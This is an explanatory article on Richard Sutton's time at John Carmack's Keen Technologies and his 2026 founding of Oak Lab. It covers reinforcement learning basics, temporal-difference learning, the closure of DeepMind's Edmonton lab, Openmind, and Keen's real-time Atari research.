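# Richard Sutton at John Carmack's Keen Technologies, and the 2026 departure to found Oak Lab

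## Who are Richard Sutton and John Carmack, and what is reinforcement learning?

Richard Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error to obtain more reward. In September 2023 he joined Keen Technologies, a small company that the game programmer John Carmack had set up to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the wide range of tasks a person can. On 13 July 2026 Sutton and his Keen colleague Khurram Javed announced that they had left to found their own company, Oak Lab.

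In the announcement, quoted in BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, Sutton wrote that Oak Lab, like Keen, believes in reinforcement learning. He criticized the neural-network methods now in general use as "weak and inefficient".

### Richard Sutton

Sutton came to computing through psychology. In Communications of the ACM's *A Rewarding Line of Work*, he recalled searching the Stanford library as an undergraduate in the mid-1970s for anything on learning and machine intelligence. He found mostly work on pattern recognition. He knew from his psychology courses that animals "do things to get rewards", but almost nobody in computing seemed to be studying that.

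Sutton did his doctorate under Andrew Barto at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst. In the early 1980s they began to formulate reinforcement learning as a general problem. Mathematicians already had a theory of decisions whose rewards come over time, called Markov decision processes, but it assumed that the decision-maker knew in advance how the world worked and where the rewards were. Barto and Sutton dropped that assumption. Their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, came out in 1998 and is still the standard one. The Association for Computing Machinery gave them the 2024 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, and singled out temporal-difference learning, a method of learning predictions, as their foremost contribution (ACM, 2025).

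After some years in corporate laboratories, Sutton moved to the University of Alberta in August 2003 and founded its Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Intelligence laboratory. According to the Canadian Encyclopedia's *Richard Sutton*, he and two Alberta colleagues also headed an Edmonton branch of Google's AI subsidiary, DeepMind, from 2017, and the branch closed in 2023 amid corporate cutbacks. Sutton joined Keen that year and remarked at the time that he had "always been somewhat out of favour" in his field.

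### "The Bitter Lesson"

Outside reinforcement learning, Sutton is probably best known for *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay of about two pages. It argues that in seventy years of AI research, general methods that can use ever more computing power have far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computation. With a fixed amount of computing power, a researcher gains most by adding what people already know about the problem. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it perform better.

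Sutton draws his evidence from the history of AI. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding human understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, in programs that learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton concludes that search and learning seem to scale without limit, and that researchers should build in only these two kinds of method and let the machine use them to discover knowledge for itself.

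Sutton grants that built-in knowledge always helps at first, but he objects that progress then levels off and the knowledge gets in the way. He supports this with a few well-chosen successes and doesn't count the times when built-in knowledge lasted. One of his examples also only partly fits his claim, because modern vision networks, as he notes, keep the idea of convolution. Convolution applies the same small pattern detector all over an image, which is itself a human insight, though a very general one.

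According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, Sutton doubts that scaling up language models leads to real intelligence. These models are the neural networks behind chatbots, and companies train them mainly to predict text. The essay can be read as an argument for making them ever larger, but Sutton does not read it that way, and its ending suggests why. He wants agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a large collection of human writing is arguably a store of what people have discovered.

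### John Carmack

Carmack is known for his engineering. He co-founded id Software in 1991 and was the lead programmer of *Wolfenstein 3D*, *Doom* and *Quake*, the games that defined the first-person shooter. He later worked on reusable rockets at Armadillo Aerospace and on a 2012 prototype of the Oculus Rift, the headset that revived virtual reality, according to a short biography from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), where Sutton is chief scientific advisor. Carmack became chief technology officer of Oculus in 2013 and stayed on after Facebook, now Meta, bought it. In 2019 he cut back to a consulting role to make time for AGI, and in December 2022 he left Meta to work on Keen, which he had founded earlier that year.

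### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program that drives a commuter home from the office would be called the agent, and the roads, traffic and weather would be its environment. Its actions are choices such as taking the highway or the back road. Its reward is −1 for every minute of the trip, so the shortest trip earns the most reward. Nobody tells the agent which road is best, so it has to try them and learn how long each takes. It also has to take the road that looks worse now and then, because otherwise it would never learn that the road had improved.

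Immediate reward alone is a poor guide to action, because a fast first mile may end in a traffic jam. The agent therefore also keeps an estimate of each situation's value, which is the total reward still to come from there. It usually takes the action with the highest total of immediate reward and estimated value of the situation that follows. Most of the difficulty lies in making these estimates accurate, and temporal-difference learning is a method for doing that.

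Sutton and Barto explain the method with a drive home in *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of their textbook. Write V(S) for the value estimate of the present situation S, R for the reward on the way to the next situation, and V(S′) for the value estimate there. The rule is:

new V(S) = V(S) + α × [R + γ × V(S′) − V(S)]

The step size α sets how far the estimate moves. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards relative to immediate ones, and it can be 1 for a short drive.

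The driver leaves the office at six on a Friday and expects to be home in 30 minutes, so V(office) = −30. Five minutes later the driver reaches the car, sees that it is raining, and now expects another 35 minutes. The reward so far is −5 and the new value estimate is −35, which together make −40. The old estimate was −30, so it was off by −10. This difference is the temporal-difference error. With a step size of 0.1, the new estimate for leaving the office is −30 + 0.1 × (−10) = −31. Next Friday the agent will expect a trip of 31 minutes. (The textbook counts the minutes as positive numbers, because its driver only makes predictions and has no route to choose.)

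A method that learns from final outcomes would have waited until the driver got home. A slow truck held the driver up that Friday and the whole trip took 43 minutes, so this method would have found an error of −13 and moved the estimate to −31.3. That is close to the temporal-difference estimate, but the temporal-difference rule had made its correction after five minutes. The other method would have had to remember every situation along the way until the trip ended.

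*Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gave this idea its first formal theory, though Sutton traced its use back to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program. He showed that one form of the method makes the same corrections as a standard outcome-based rule while often needing only 1/M of the memory, where M is the greatest number of steps before the outcome arrives. He also argued that temporal-difference methods learn more from limited experience. Suppose a player reaches an unfamiliar position that leads to a familiar one, which loses nine games in ten, but this time the player happens to win. A method that learns only from outcomes will rate the unfamiliar position as a winning one because of one lucky game, whereas a temporal-difference method will rate it as bad because it led to a position that usually loses. This advantage depends on the familiar position's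 rating being sound, since any error in it passes back to the unfamiliar one.

### Weights, step sizes and stored experience

An agent can keep its value estimates in a table if there are only a few situations. A camera produces far too many different images for that, so the agent computes its estimates with a neural network, which is a large formula. The agent learns by adjusting numbers in the formula called weights.

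In the simplest case, the estimate is a weighted sum of the inputs. Sutton started from a 1960 rule that changes each weight by the step size times the error times that weight's input. Suppose the commuting agent has three inputs, for rain, Friday and a red car in front, each equal to 1 when it applies. If all three apply, the error is −10 and the step size is 0.1, then all three weights change by −1. Rain and Friday may well affect the commute, but the rule changes the red-car weight by the same amount even though the car's color is irrelevant. Over many trips, that weight will drift up and down around zero, adding a little noise to the predictions.

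Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train a neural network, extends this rule to networks with many layers. A procedure called backpropagation calculates the gradient, which is how much the error would change if each weight moved slightly. SGD then moves every weight a small way in the direction that reduces the error. It is called "stochastic" because each step uses one example, or a small random batch, instead of all the data that an exact calculation would need. Sutton and Javed object to how the red-car weight behaves. According to The Next Web, they argue that SGD spreads the blame for every error over all the weights. Their remedy builds on IDBD, an algorithm Sutton published in 1992 that learns a separate step size for each weight.

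Choosing a step size is hard even without irrelevant inputs. In the textbook's example, the driver leaves the highway expecting 15 more minutes, but gets stuck behind the truck and takes 23. A step size of one half would raise the estimate to 19 minutes. Sutton and Barto say this is probably too much, since the truck was probably just bad luck. A very small step size avoids that mistake, but the estimate would then take months to adjust if permanent roadworks made the trip longer.

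Many agents also use a replay buffer, a store of past experience that the agent samples as it learns. The agent can learn from the same event many times, and mixing old examples with new ones stops the network from adjusting itself entirely to the last few minutes. The buffer requires memory and extra computation. Keen used one in its own work. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Sutton and Carmack, describes a game-playing robot that reserves part of each training batch for its newest experience and fills the rest with random draws from the buffer. A month after that paper's June 2026 date, Oak Lab's website was advertising algorithms that neither store nor replay data.

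### Fixed weights and continual learning

Most neural networks learn only before anyone uses them. Developers train a large language model on a huge body of text, adjust it further to suit its purpose, then freeze the weights and release it. A chatbot can use what a person tells it within a conversation, but its weights normally stay the same. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports that to add a lot of new data, developers have most often discarded the old network and trained another from scratch on the old and new data together, which may cost millions of dollars for a language model.

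Reinforcement learning does not by itself change this. ACM points out that ChatGPT went through reinforcement learning from human feedback, but that was part of its training. Sutton uses the term more strictly. In a 2017 interview quoted by The Canadian Encyclopedia, he defined it as learning from rewards "during normal interaction with the world". Learning that continues for as long as the system is in use is called continual learning, and the agent's run-time experience is what it senses, does and gets rewarded for in that time.

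Developers have at least two reasons not to leave learning switched on. One is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old knowledge when a neural network trains on new examples. The same weights store everything the network has learned, so a commuting agent that spent the winter learning about snow might have lost its estimates for dry roads by spring. The other is loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes worse at learning anything new after long training. Sutton helped document this as a co-author of the 2024 paper, in which Dohare and colleagues gave networks a long series of small tasks. Each task was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. On the early tasks the networks got up to 88% of test images right. By the 2,000th they did little better than a linear network, about the simplest kind, and with some step sizes they did worse. Continual backpropagation, a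 variant that keeps resetting a tiny share of the least-used units to new random values, prevented the decline.

Sutton has since called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast episode about Oak Lab. The picture experiments do not establish that. In the series of pairs, the researchers tested each network only on the pair it had just learned. In a second experiment, which added new classes of picture a few at a time, they continued training on the old classes to keep forgetting from affecting the results.

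## How did Sutton come to join Keen Technologies in 2023?

### DeepMind's Edmonton laboratory

Before joining Keen, Sutton spent five and a half years at DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014. In Amii's *UAlberta Expertise Brings DeepMind Lab to Edmonton* (2017), DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, recalled first meeting Sutton seven years earlier, when the company was "just a handful of people with a big idea". Sutton became the company's first advisor.

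In July 2017 DeepMind announced its first research laboratory outside the United Kingdom, in Edmonton, which Hassabis called the obvious choice because Sutton worked there. Sutton led the laboratory with two other University of Alberta professors, Michael Bowling, who had built poker-playing programs, and Patrick Pilarski, who worked on artificial limbs. All three kept their university posts and divided their time. The laboratory opened with ten people and had 27 when it closed.

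Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced the closure of DeepMind's Edmonton office in January 2023, days after Google said it would cut about 12,000 jobs. A spokesperson gave cost as the reason, according to The Canadian Press' *Alphabet to close Edmonton office of AI subsidiary DeepMind* (2023). Edmonton was the only international site that DeepMind managed itself, and it used more resources than the offices in Google's own buildings. Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Lays Off Some Staff, Closes Canadian Office* (2023) reports that an internal memo offered the engineers and researchers a transfer, while support staff would lose their jobs.

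The timing suggested another reason. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few weeks earlier, and Google was hurrying to bring out similar products. Snyder and Hemmadi (2023), in *Why DeepMind Alberta won’t be part of Google’s AI future*, suggested that a laboratory for basic research in reinforcement learning no longer seemed vital to the company. Amii's chief executive, Cam Linke, thought this entirely possible but warned that he was speculating from outside. Google did not give it as a reason, and Sutton didn't claim to know the reasons. He told Kennedy-Glans (2023), in *Edmonton AI guru Rich Sutton has lost his DeepMind*, that DeepMind would now do less reinforcement learning and more work on language models, which he thought would prove to be a mistake.

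Sutton could have asked for a transfer when DeepMind closed its Edmonton office, but soon after the closure he wrote on Twitter that he, Bowling and Pilarski would stay in Alberta without it. In 2021 he had named the office as one of his reasons for wanting to stay in Edmonton, according to The Logic's *Alphabet closure of DeepMind Alberta marks setback for province's AI sector*. On 1 February, Snyder (2023) reported in *AI pioneer eyes new Alberta-based venture after parting ways with Google’s DeepMind* that Sutton was leaving Google altogether.

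In that interview Sutton said the closure had freed the three of them to concentrate on the Alberta Plan, their 2022 research outline for agents that never stop learning. "At DeepMind we weren't entirely our own masters", he said. He did not see language models as "the most fruitful way to make fundamental progress". He had sounded more content in 2021, when he told The Logic that DeepMind and Alphabet both understood that basic research takes a long time. Alphabet employed him at the time, which gave him a reason to be tactful, and he also had reason to make the best of the closure afterwards.

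### Openmind

In February Sutton had not decided whether his next venture would be a non-profit or a startup. By March he had settled on a non-profit that would publish all its work without patenting any of it, funded by donors and by companies that wanted the research done. When Kennedy-Glans suggested that this sounded like a Canadian OpenAI, he agreed, provided she meant OpenAI before it became commercial.

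Sutton presented the plan in May at Upper Bound, Amii's AI conference, under the name OpenMind Research. According to Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023), he divided AI into "Tool AI", such as ChatGPT, which is powerful only when a person uses it, and "Agent AI", which learns from its own experience. OpenMind would work on Agent AI.

Sutton also used this division to argue against fears that AI will wipe out humanity. To people who worry that a tool might turn into an agent by itself, he replied that this can't happen by chance because building an agent takes a lot of work. That reply doesn't address agents that people build on purpose, as Sutton himself hoped to do. He was simply optimistic about those, and compared them to children who might one day teach their parents something fundamental.

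Two former colleagues from DeepMind's Edmonton office joined him. Joseph Modayil, later a co-author of Keen's *Physical Atari* paper, was the research scientist, and Melanie Marvin ran operations. In *AI pioneer Richard Sutton announces new venture Open Mind Research*, Golob (2023) gave October as the launch date.

Openmind opened in November 2023, after Sutton had joined Keen. Its $4.8 million in funding came from the Canadian arm of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Canada had restricted Huawei's work with universities on security grounds, but the company could still deal with individual researchers. Sutton would run the institute separately from his university job, and neither Openmind nor Huawei would seek intellectual property rights, according to Academica's *UAlberta professor launches Openmind Research Institute with Huawei funding*, a digest of The Globe and Mail's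 reporting.

The Globe article, which China Watch Canada (2023) reposted, lists Sutton, Modayil and the Alberta computer scientist Randy Goebel as directors. Based on a background document that Sutton supplied, it also reports that Openmind would set its research program independently of its funders. In The Peak's *Huawei backs new Canadian AI lab*, Sutton defended the arrangement as an example of how contact with China could be productive for open research.

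### Carmack's route to Keen

Carmack came to AI later and mostly on his own. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, an early 2023 interview, he said that about four years earlier he had gone away for a week with a computer and a stack of reading, and had rebuilt the basic methods of machine learning until he felt able to talk seriously with a researcher. Then Sam Altman of OpenAI invited him to a conference, where Altman's colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever tried to recruit him. Carmack was flattered, since he was no expert, and began to think about what he could contribute to the field. He asked Sutskever for a reading list, received about 40 papers that supposedly covered 90% of what mattered, and worked through them all.

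At the time, Carmack was still at Oculus. He thought Facebook was spending large sums badly, and his five-year contract from the sale of Oculus was ending. In his 2019 announcement, reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, he wrote that he had wondered how he would do on a problem whose solution "really isn't in sight", and that he wanted to try one before he got too old.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *John Carmack* episode in August 2022, Carmack said he had narrowed his choice to cheap nuclear fission or AGI. Fission would have meant politics and sizeable teams, which he disliked. He thought AGI was perhaps the best chance in history for one person to make a great difference, because he expected the program to need only tens of thousands of lines of code, which one person could write. A web browser, by comparison, has millions. He guessed that fewer than six key insights were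 missing, and that each would fit on the back of an envelope.

His argument for such a short program came from biology. In the Dallas Innovates interview he said that all of a person's DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information, and he put the brain's share at about 40 megabytes, so the instructions for building something that can learn as people do must be fairly short. He added that the source code of GPT-3, a large language model, was also short, apart from the general software underneath it. A short program can still be very hard to find, and we can't judge how hard from either comparison.

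Keen raised US$20 million in August 2022. Nat Friedman, a former head of the software site GitHub, and Daniel Gross, co-founder of the search company Cue, led the round. According to Amii, the other investors were Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, Tobi Lütke of the e-commerce company Shopify, the chip designer Jim Keller, and the investment firms Sequoia Capital and Capital Factory.

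Dallas Innovates' *Legendary Dallas Innovator John Carmack Raises $20M for Artificial General Intelligence Startup* reports that Carmack first meant to fund his research himself, as a "Victorian gentleman scientist", but took outside money because he thought having other investors would make him more disciplined. He left Meta that December.

Carmack planned to spend the $20 million slowly. He told Dallas Innovates that AGI was a ten-year task and that he saw no sense in using up the money within two years and then raising hundreds of millions more for computers. He wanted to find the missing insights first. He also ruled out any near-term product, and had turned down a former Oculus partner's proposal to build a company that would generate content for games.

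Carmack told his investors only that there was a "non-negligible chance" he would work out some of the important pieces. He reasoned that if he had a couple of percent chance of solving the whole problem, and the solution was worth trillions, then it wasn't a bad bet for someone who could afford to lose. A 2% chance of one trillion dollars has an expected value of $20 billion, a thousand times what Keen had raised. But the 2% is a guess, and if the real chance is lower, the expected value falls in proportion.

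During this period, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that AGI did not need a physical body. He thought researchers who insisted on one were "tying a huge weight to their ankles", because mechanical parts fail and a robot cannot practice faster than real time. Keen nevertheless later built a robot that plays Atari games.

### The announcement of 25 September 2023

Sutton and Carmack announced their partnership at Amii's headquarters in Edmonton on the evening of Monday 25 September 2023. Bowling was also there, and Amii's *Fireside Chat* (2023) advertised a public conversation between him and Carmack that evening, which sold out. *AI pioneer Sutton partners with ex-Meta executive to counter industry ‘groupthink’* (Snyder, 2023) described Keen as a five-person company. Sutton would lead its research into the principles underlying AI, including what intelligence is and how a machine can learn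 it.

The press release does not explain how the two men came to work together, but Carmack's earlier interview offers some hints. He was already looking through research from the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s for ideas that had failed only because computers were too slow, and Sutton published his early work in those years. Carmack also said he might find a couple of clever things and then "partner up with somebody else". The release presents Sutton's work at Keen as a continuation of the Alberta Plan, so he could join without changing his research.

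When he joined Keen, Sutton remained a professor at the University of Alberta and chief scientific advisor at Amii, and he kept his government-backed research chair. He stayed in Edmonton, although Keen was based in Dallas. He was also about to launch Openmind.

Accounts of his position at Keen differ slightly. The press release calls it a partnership, TechSpot's *John Carmack foresees a breakthrough in artificial general intelligence by 2030* reports that Keen "hired" him, and Amii's *Richard S. Sutton* lists him as a research scientist there. Whether he owned part of the company, what he was paid and how much time he agreed to give Keen are not public. He probably worked part-time, as he had at DeepMind, but this is an inference from his many other duties.

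With the new job, Sutton belonged both to Openmind, which was to give its results away, and to Keen, which had venture investors. Taproot Edmonton's *Tech pioneers partner to create artificial general intelligence by 2030* (2023) reports that both men promised to focus on learning before products. But Carmack called himself "unashamedly a capitalist" at the event and said that the work could make him a trillionaire if everything went well.

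### The goals for 2030

Sutton and Carmack both gave 2030 as a rough date, but they did not describe the same result.

| Source | What should exist by about 2030 |
|---|---|
| Carmack before the partnership, to Dallas Innovates | A 60% chance of "clear signs of life" of AGI |
| Press release, on Amii's website | A "genuine AI prototype", including AGI "signs of life" |
| Sutton, to Snyder | Fundamental algorithms that could go into an intelligent program |
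| Carmack, to Snyder | Loosely, a prototype with the general intelligence of a toddler or young child |

Sutton's version is the least demanding, because a company can produce useful algorithms without building a machine that anyone would call intelligent. The 60% forecast covered the whole field, so another company's success would have made it come true. The headline in Taproot Edmonton, about the two men creating AGI itself by 2030, goes further than any of the goals in the table.

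"Signs of life" is also vague. Carmack explained it to Dallas Innovates as a being that most people would recognize as intelligent and conscious, roughly on a human level. On the podcast he had described something much less capable, a toddler with severe learning difficulties who can still enjoy a favorite TV show or video game and learn from a teacher in a recognizably human way. The press release includes no test for whether Keen had achieved it.

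Carmack aimed for an AI like a toddler, even though chatbots could already write essays in 2023, because a toddler can learn. He told Dallas Innovates that the creature he had in mind couldn't even do multiplication, but people could interact with it and teach it things. Engineers and developmental psychologists could then take over its education. On the podcast, he explained that, unlike schoolteachers, they could restore an earlier copy of it after a bad lesson, or try two lessons on identical copies and keep the better copy.

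Carmack did not claim to know how to reach that point. "We don't even have line of sight", he told Snyder, meaning that nobody could yet list the problems that had to be solved. In his earlier work on games, rockets and virtual reality, by contrast, he had always been able to see roughly how to get from what existed to what he wanted. He thought the problems of AGI were within human reach, but he had no plan from which to work out a date. He based his forecast of 2030 on his sense of how fast the field was moving and how few ideas were missing.

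Taproot Edmonton quotes Sutton calling it "truly audacious" for such a small team to compete with companies that had thousands of technical staff and were spending billions. He said that he and Carmack thought they could do it, "or at least we can make a contribution".

### What each man saw in the other

In the press release, Sutton called Carmack "one of the world's greatest system engineers". A systems engineer makes all the parts of a computer work together quickly, which Carmack had done for games and headsets. Carmack said that Sutton's writings had been "formative" to his own education in AI. According to Sutton, they had different strengths but agreed on what was needed to create an artificial mind. Carmack said they both put "agency and the temporal" at the center. Agency means choosing actions and living with the results, and "the temporal" means that an agent has to do this as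 time passes, with each moment affecting the next.

They also agreed that the field had too few ideas. Carmack had complained of "groupthink" months before the partnership. He said that OpenAI, then Google, then Facebook had released image generators within a few months because they hired from the same pool of academic researchers and could quickly reproduce each other's work. Sutton spoke to Snyder of "copycatting" and gave the rush to build chatbots after ChatGPT as an example. Such copying is good evidence that the companies were moving in the same direction, but weaker evidence that the direction was wrong, since companies also copy things that work.

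Carmack told Dallas Innovates that the rest of the industry was doing a great job, and that the tools of deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers, would almost certainly lead to AGI. He compared himself to a random starting point in machine learning. Training can settle on a solution that is better only than similar ones, so researchers sometimes start several networks from different random weights and keep the best. He reasoned that a few people should start somewhere other than where the industry had, even though most would fail, because nobody knew whether the industry had started in the right place.

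Sutton told Snyder that he thought of himself as a bit of a rebel, but that he and Carmack both considered their approach "obviously the right thing to do".

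## What research programme did Keen follow while Sutton was there?

Carmack gave the fullest public account of Keen's research in May 2025, in a talk at Amii's Upper Bound conference. According to Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), he argued that AI researchers had become too comfortable with "turn-based" simulations, and that building robust agents requires confronting the "messy challenges of reality". His notes and slides, which are also public, go into much more detail.

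### Research, not product

In Keen Technologies' slides, *Research Directions*, Carmack names six researchers: himself, Sutton, Joseph Modayil, Khurram Javed, Gloria Kennickell and Lucas Nestler. Some came from universities and some from industry. In his *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (Keen Technologies, 2025), he calls Sutton's arrival "unexpected" and says he had read Sutton's textbook twice. He and Sutton had "a lot of aligned views, with some healthy differences of opinion".

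On one slide, Carmack described the company's work as "Research, not product", because he thought there were still fundamental discoveries to make. He wrote that research was a notable change from systems engineering, but that he was enjoying it.

He had also chosen not to work on language models. He found their achievements "awe inspiring", but thought few people outside the field appreciated how a model can "know everything without learning anything". He compared training these models on random samples of text to throwing everything into a blender. He wanted to work instead on learning from a stream of experience, as people and animals do. Besides, plenty of people were already improving language models.

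Carmack was a little worried that language models might make this work unnecessary. He wrote that if a model could learn its way around an environment its training data had never covered, just by being asked to, that would be an important "Bitter Lesson", even if it learned very inefficiently. Epoch AI, a research group, tests for something similar by having AI systems repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. When it introduced the test, it saw little evidence that they learned from experience, though newer models may do better.

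### Early missteps

Carmack originally planned to start with television. He expected an agent that had watched a lot of video to understand, for example, that objects still exist when out of sight, which would make games easier to learn. He imagined an endless "video wall" of programs and games that the agent would explore out of curiosity. He later listed this among his missteps, because playing several games already raised plenty of fundamental problems without video.

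He also thought he had worked at too low a level. He began by writing his own code for graphics processors, the chips that train neural networks, and moved up through a series of ready-made libraries to PyTorch, a standard toolkit that makes experiments much quicker to set up. He put off larger experiments for too long as well, and worked on local machines before renting remote ones.

Carmack's choice of games was another misstep. He started with the Sega Master System, a 1980s console, partly because its games were a step up from Atari's and partly "to just be a little contrarian". But hardly anyone else used those games for research, so he had little to compare his results with, and he switched to Atari.

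### Why Atari

Researchers had been using games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s, for more than a decade. DeepMind's *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) presented a program that learned seven of them from screen images, using the same network design and learning algorithm for each. Programs called bots had long beaten people at computer games, but they read the game's internal data. Carmack remembered saying years earlier that nobody could write a program to play from the pixels alone, and that anyone who did would deserve to win.

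DeepMind's result looked less impressive to Carmack when he considered how much practice such programs needed. Researchers typically report scores after 200 million frames, which at 60 frames a second is 38 days of nonstop play. A graduate student can learn one of these games in an hour or so. But he also pointed out that the program starts out like a newborn, and a baby that mastered a video game in its first month would be impressive.

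By 2025, programs given hundreds of millions of frames had reached or passed the best reported human scores on most of the games. Carmack had little interest in raising those scores further and was more interested in Atari 100k, a test of fast learning on 26 games. The agent gets 100,000 actions per game, or 400,000 frames (*Unsupervised Learning of Object Keypoints for Perception and Control*, 2019), which is less than two hours of play. According to an abstract on the website of Mila, a Quebec AI institute, an agent called BBF achieved superhuman performance on this test.

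Carmack had reservations about such results. Scores vary a lot from run to run. The games in Atari 100k are also deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same result, and an agent can do well by memorizing a sequence of moves without looking at the screen. To prevent this, researchers can use "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes repeats the agent's last action instead of carrying out the new one.

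Atari games still suited Keen because commercial designers had made them, so researchers could not shape them, even unintentionally, to favor their own ideas. The games also differ so much that an odd failure in one can reveal a weakness in the algorithm. *Pokémon* and *Minecraft* would add difficulties without helping to solve the remaining ones, and would tempt researchers to let the agent read the game's internal data.

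But most Atari agents see the last few frames together, and this short record is usually all the memory they need. Carmack called it "unfortunately effective", since it gives researchers little reason to work out how an agent could learn to maintain a longer memory of its own.

### A world that does not wait

In most reinforcement learning software, the game pauses after each frame until the agent chooses an action, as in chess. In the real world, things keep happening while the agent thinks. Carmack proposed reversing this arrangement, so that the environment runs at its own pace and calls the agent.

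This makes speed matter, because an agent can act only as often as it can compute a decision. Carmack found that older algorithms could make 15 decisions a second on a consumer computer, or one every four frames. Some newer algorithms, which learn from less experience, were orders of magnitude too slow.

Delay is another difficulty. People take more than 160 milliseconds on average to react to something on a screen, which is about ten frames of an Atari game. When Carmack added a delay, the older algorithms got gradually worse, and the decline was faster in *Breakout* than in *Ms. Pac-Man*. Many newer ones failed badly because they learn to predict what each action will do, and their designers had assumed that actions would take effect at once. Telling the algorithm the exact length of the delay restored much of the performance, but Carmack thought this avoided the problem, since an agent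 in the real world would have to cope with delays that nobody had measured for it.

Others had studied this before Keen. Javed and colleagues call it real-time reinforcement learning and cite earlier work, including a 2018 paper that Sutton co-wrote. Keen's contribution was a robot that played Atari games.

Carmack also wanted the agent to learn from one game at a time. Many researchers train a single network on dozens of copies of a game running in parallel, and he called these copies "a crutch". Successive frames of one game look nearly the same, so an agent learning from a single copy keeps making similar adjustments. Using many copies gives it a varied sample at every step. Carmack accepted that parallel copies would speed up learning and be important for training an AGI. But animals learn from one stream of experience, and he thought that if an algorithm can't, researchers should find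 and fix what is wrong with it.

### Forgetting and transfer

Carmack wanted an agent that could learn a game, spend millions of steps on others, and then quickly play the first one well again. People keep much of a skill for years without practice. One agent can learn many games if it practices them all in the same period, but when a standard agent returns to an old game, it plays almost at random. It relearns the game faster than it first learned it, so it has kept something, but Carmack called this "unacceptable".

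This is catastrophic forgetting. Carmack pointed out that changing any weight alters the network's value estimates for every situation, at least slightly. If the changes made while learning a new game are random with respect to the old one, they may partly cancel out, but over billions of steps even random drift destroys what the network had learned.

One possible remedy is to store everything and keep practicing on it. Carmack thought terabytes of storage were reasonable. At one byte per pixel, an hour of Atari takes up about 7 gigabytes uncompressed, so a terabyte would hold almost six days of play. Sutton and Modayil preferred what Carmack called "streaming RL", which uses no replay buffer. Keen Technologies' notes show that Carmack doubted this could work for varied tasks over days of training. He admitted that brains don't store raw recordings, but thought long-term memory of events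 was different from knowing how to act.

Even an agent that stores everything can fail to correct its mistakes if it only studies recordings. Suppose it overrates a move in an old game. If it were still playing, it would try the move, do badly and correct the estimate. Without playing, it may never discover the error, and it will use the wrong estimate to calculate others. Carmack warned that such an agent can drift into "a coherent fantasy untested by reality".

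He ruled out telling the agent which game it is playing, because a person who reaches a new level gets no such label. He also ruled out timing changes in the training to match the switches between games, for instance by making the agent try more random moves whenever a new game begins.

Carmack also wanted agents to get better at learning new games. He complained that even the best agents play "like an idiot" when they start a new game, and thought that an agent with weeks of practice on dozens of games should do better. He considered this goal far off. OpenAI had held a contest, Gotta Learn Fast, to encourage transfer between levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, but by his account the winners learned each test level from scratch, because a million steps was enough to do so. He also said that Gato, a DeepMind network trained on many tasks at once, learned a new game less well than a network that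 started from nothing. When earlier learning does harm in this way, the effect is known as negative transfer.

Carmack connected this with loss of plasticity, the decline in learning ability that Sutton had helped to document. He suggested that an agent might have to learn slowly at first so that it could learn fast later. If so, tests that reward only fast learning of a single game would favor the wrong agents.

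### Rewards and exploration

Most Atari games give points every few seconds, and reinforcement learning works best with frequent rewards. Most human tasks give no reward until the end. An agent that gets one reward after hundreds of actions has to work out which of them earned it. In a few Atari games, such as *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall!*, rewards are so rare that an agent playing at random hardly ever finds one. Carmack said agents still needed orders of magnitude more practice than people at these games. He noted that researchers could make any game this hard by giving the agent its total score only when it lost a life or the game ended.

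Carmack hoped that curiosity might help, in the form of an extra reward that the agent gives itself for discovering something. He also wondered how an agent would behave in a room full of Atari games, where a person would play one for a while, get bored and move to another. He asked, "Can agents rage quit?" He considered rewarding the agent for each new score among its ten best on a game, but noticed that it could then play badly on purpose to collect rewards for improving.

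Agents usually explore by choosing a random action some of the time. Carmack thought this "can't be right". If an agent makes 15 decisions a second and 10% are random, it makes a random move about every two-thirds of a second. In *Q\*bert* the player spends half the game at the edge of the board, where one wrong move loses a life. With 1% random moves, agents scored much better. But an agent that never explores may get stuck permanently in a game that starts only when it presses the fire button. An Atari joystick allows 18 actions, while a modern game controller has billions of combinations, so trying them at random would be hopeless.

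An agent that makes a new choice at every moment also tends to jitter. If it chooses 60 times a second, each choice has so little effect that the agent can hardly tell a good action from a bad one. *Breakout* rewards quick reactions, but Carmack found that agents learned it less well at that rate. He thought options, ways of behaving that last for many moments, might solve this. They were central to the agent design Sutton was working on.

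### Doubts about neural networks

Carmack suspected that generalization and plasticity conflict. To generalize, an agent has to ignore details. The commuting agent should learn that the color of the car in front does not matter. But if the city later painted its snowplows red, the color would matter, and the agent would have to notice a detail it had learned to ignore. Carmack admitted that researchers had no strong theory of either ability.

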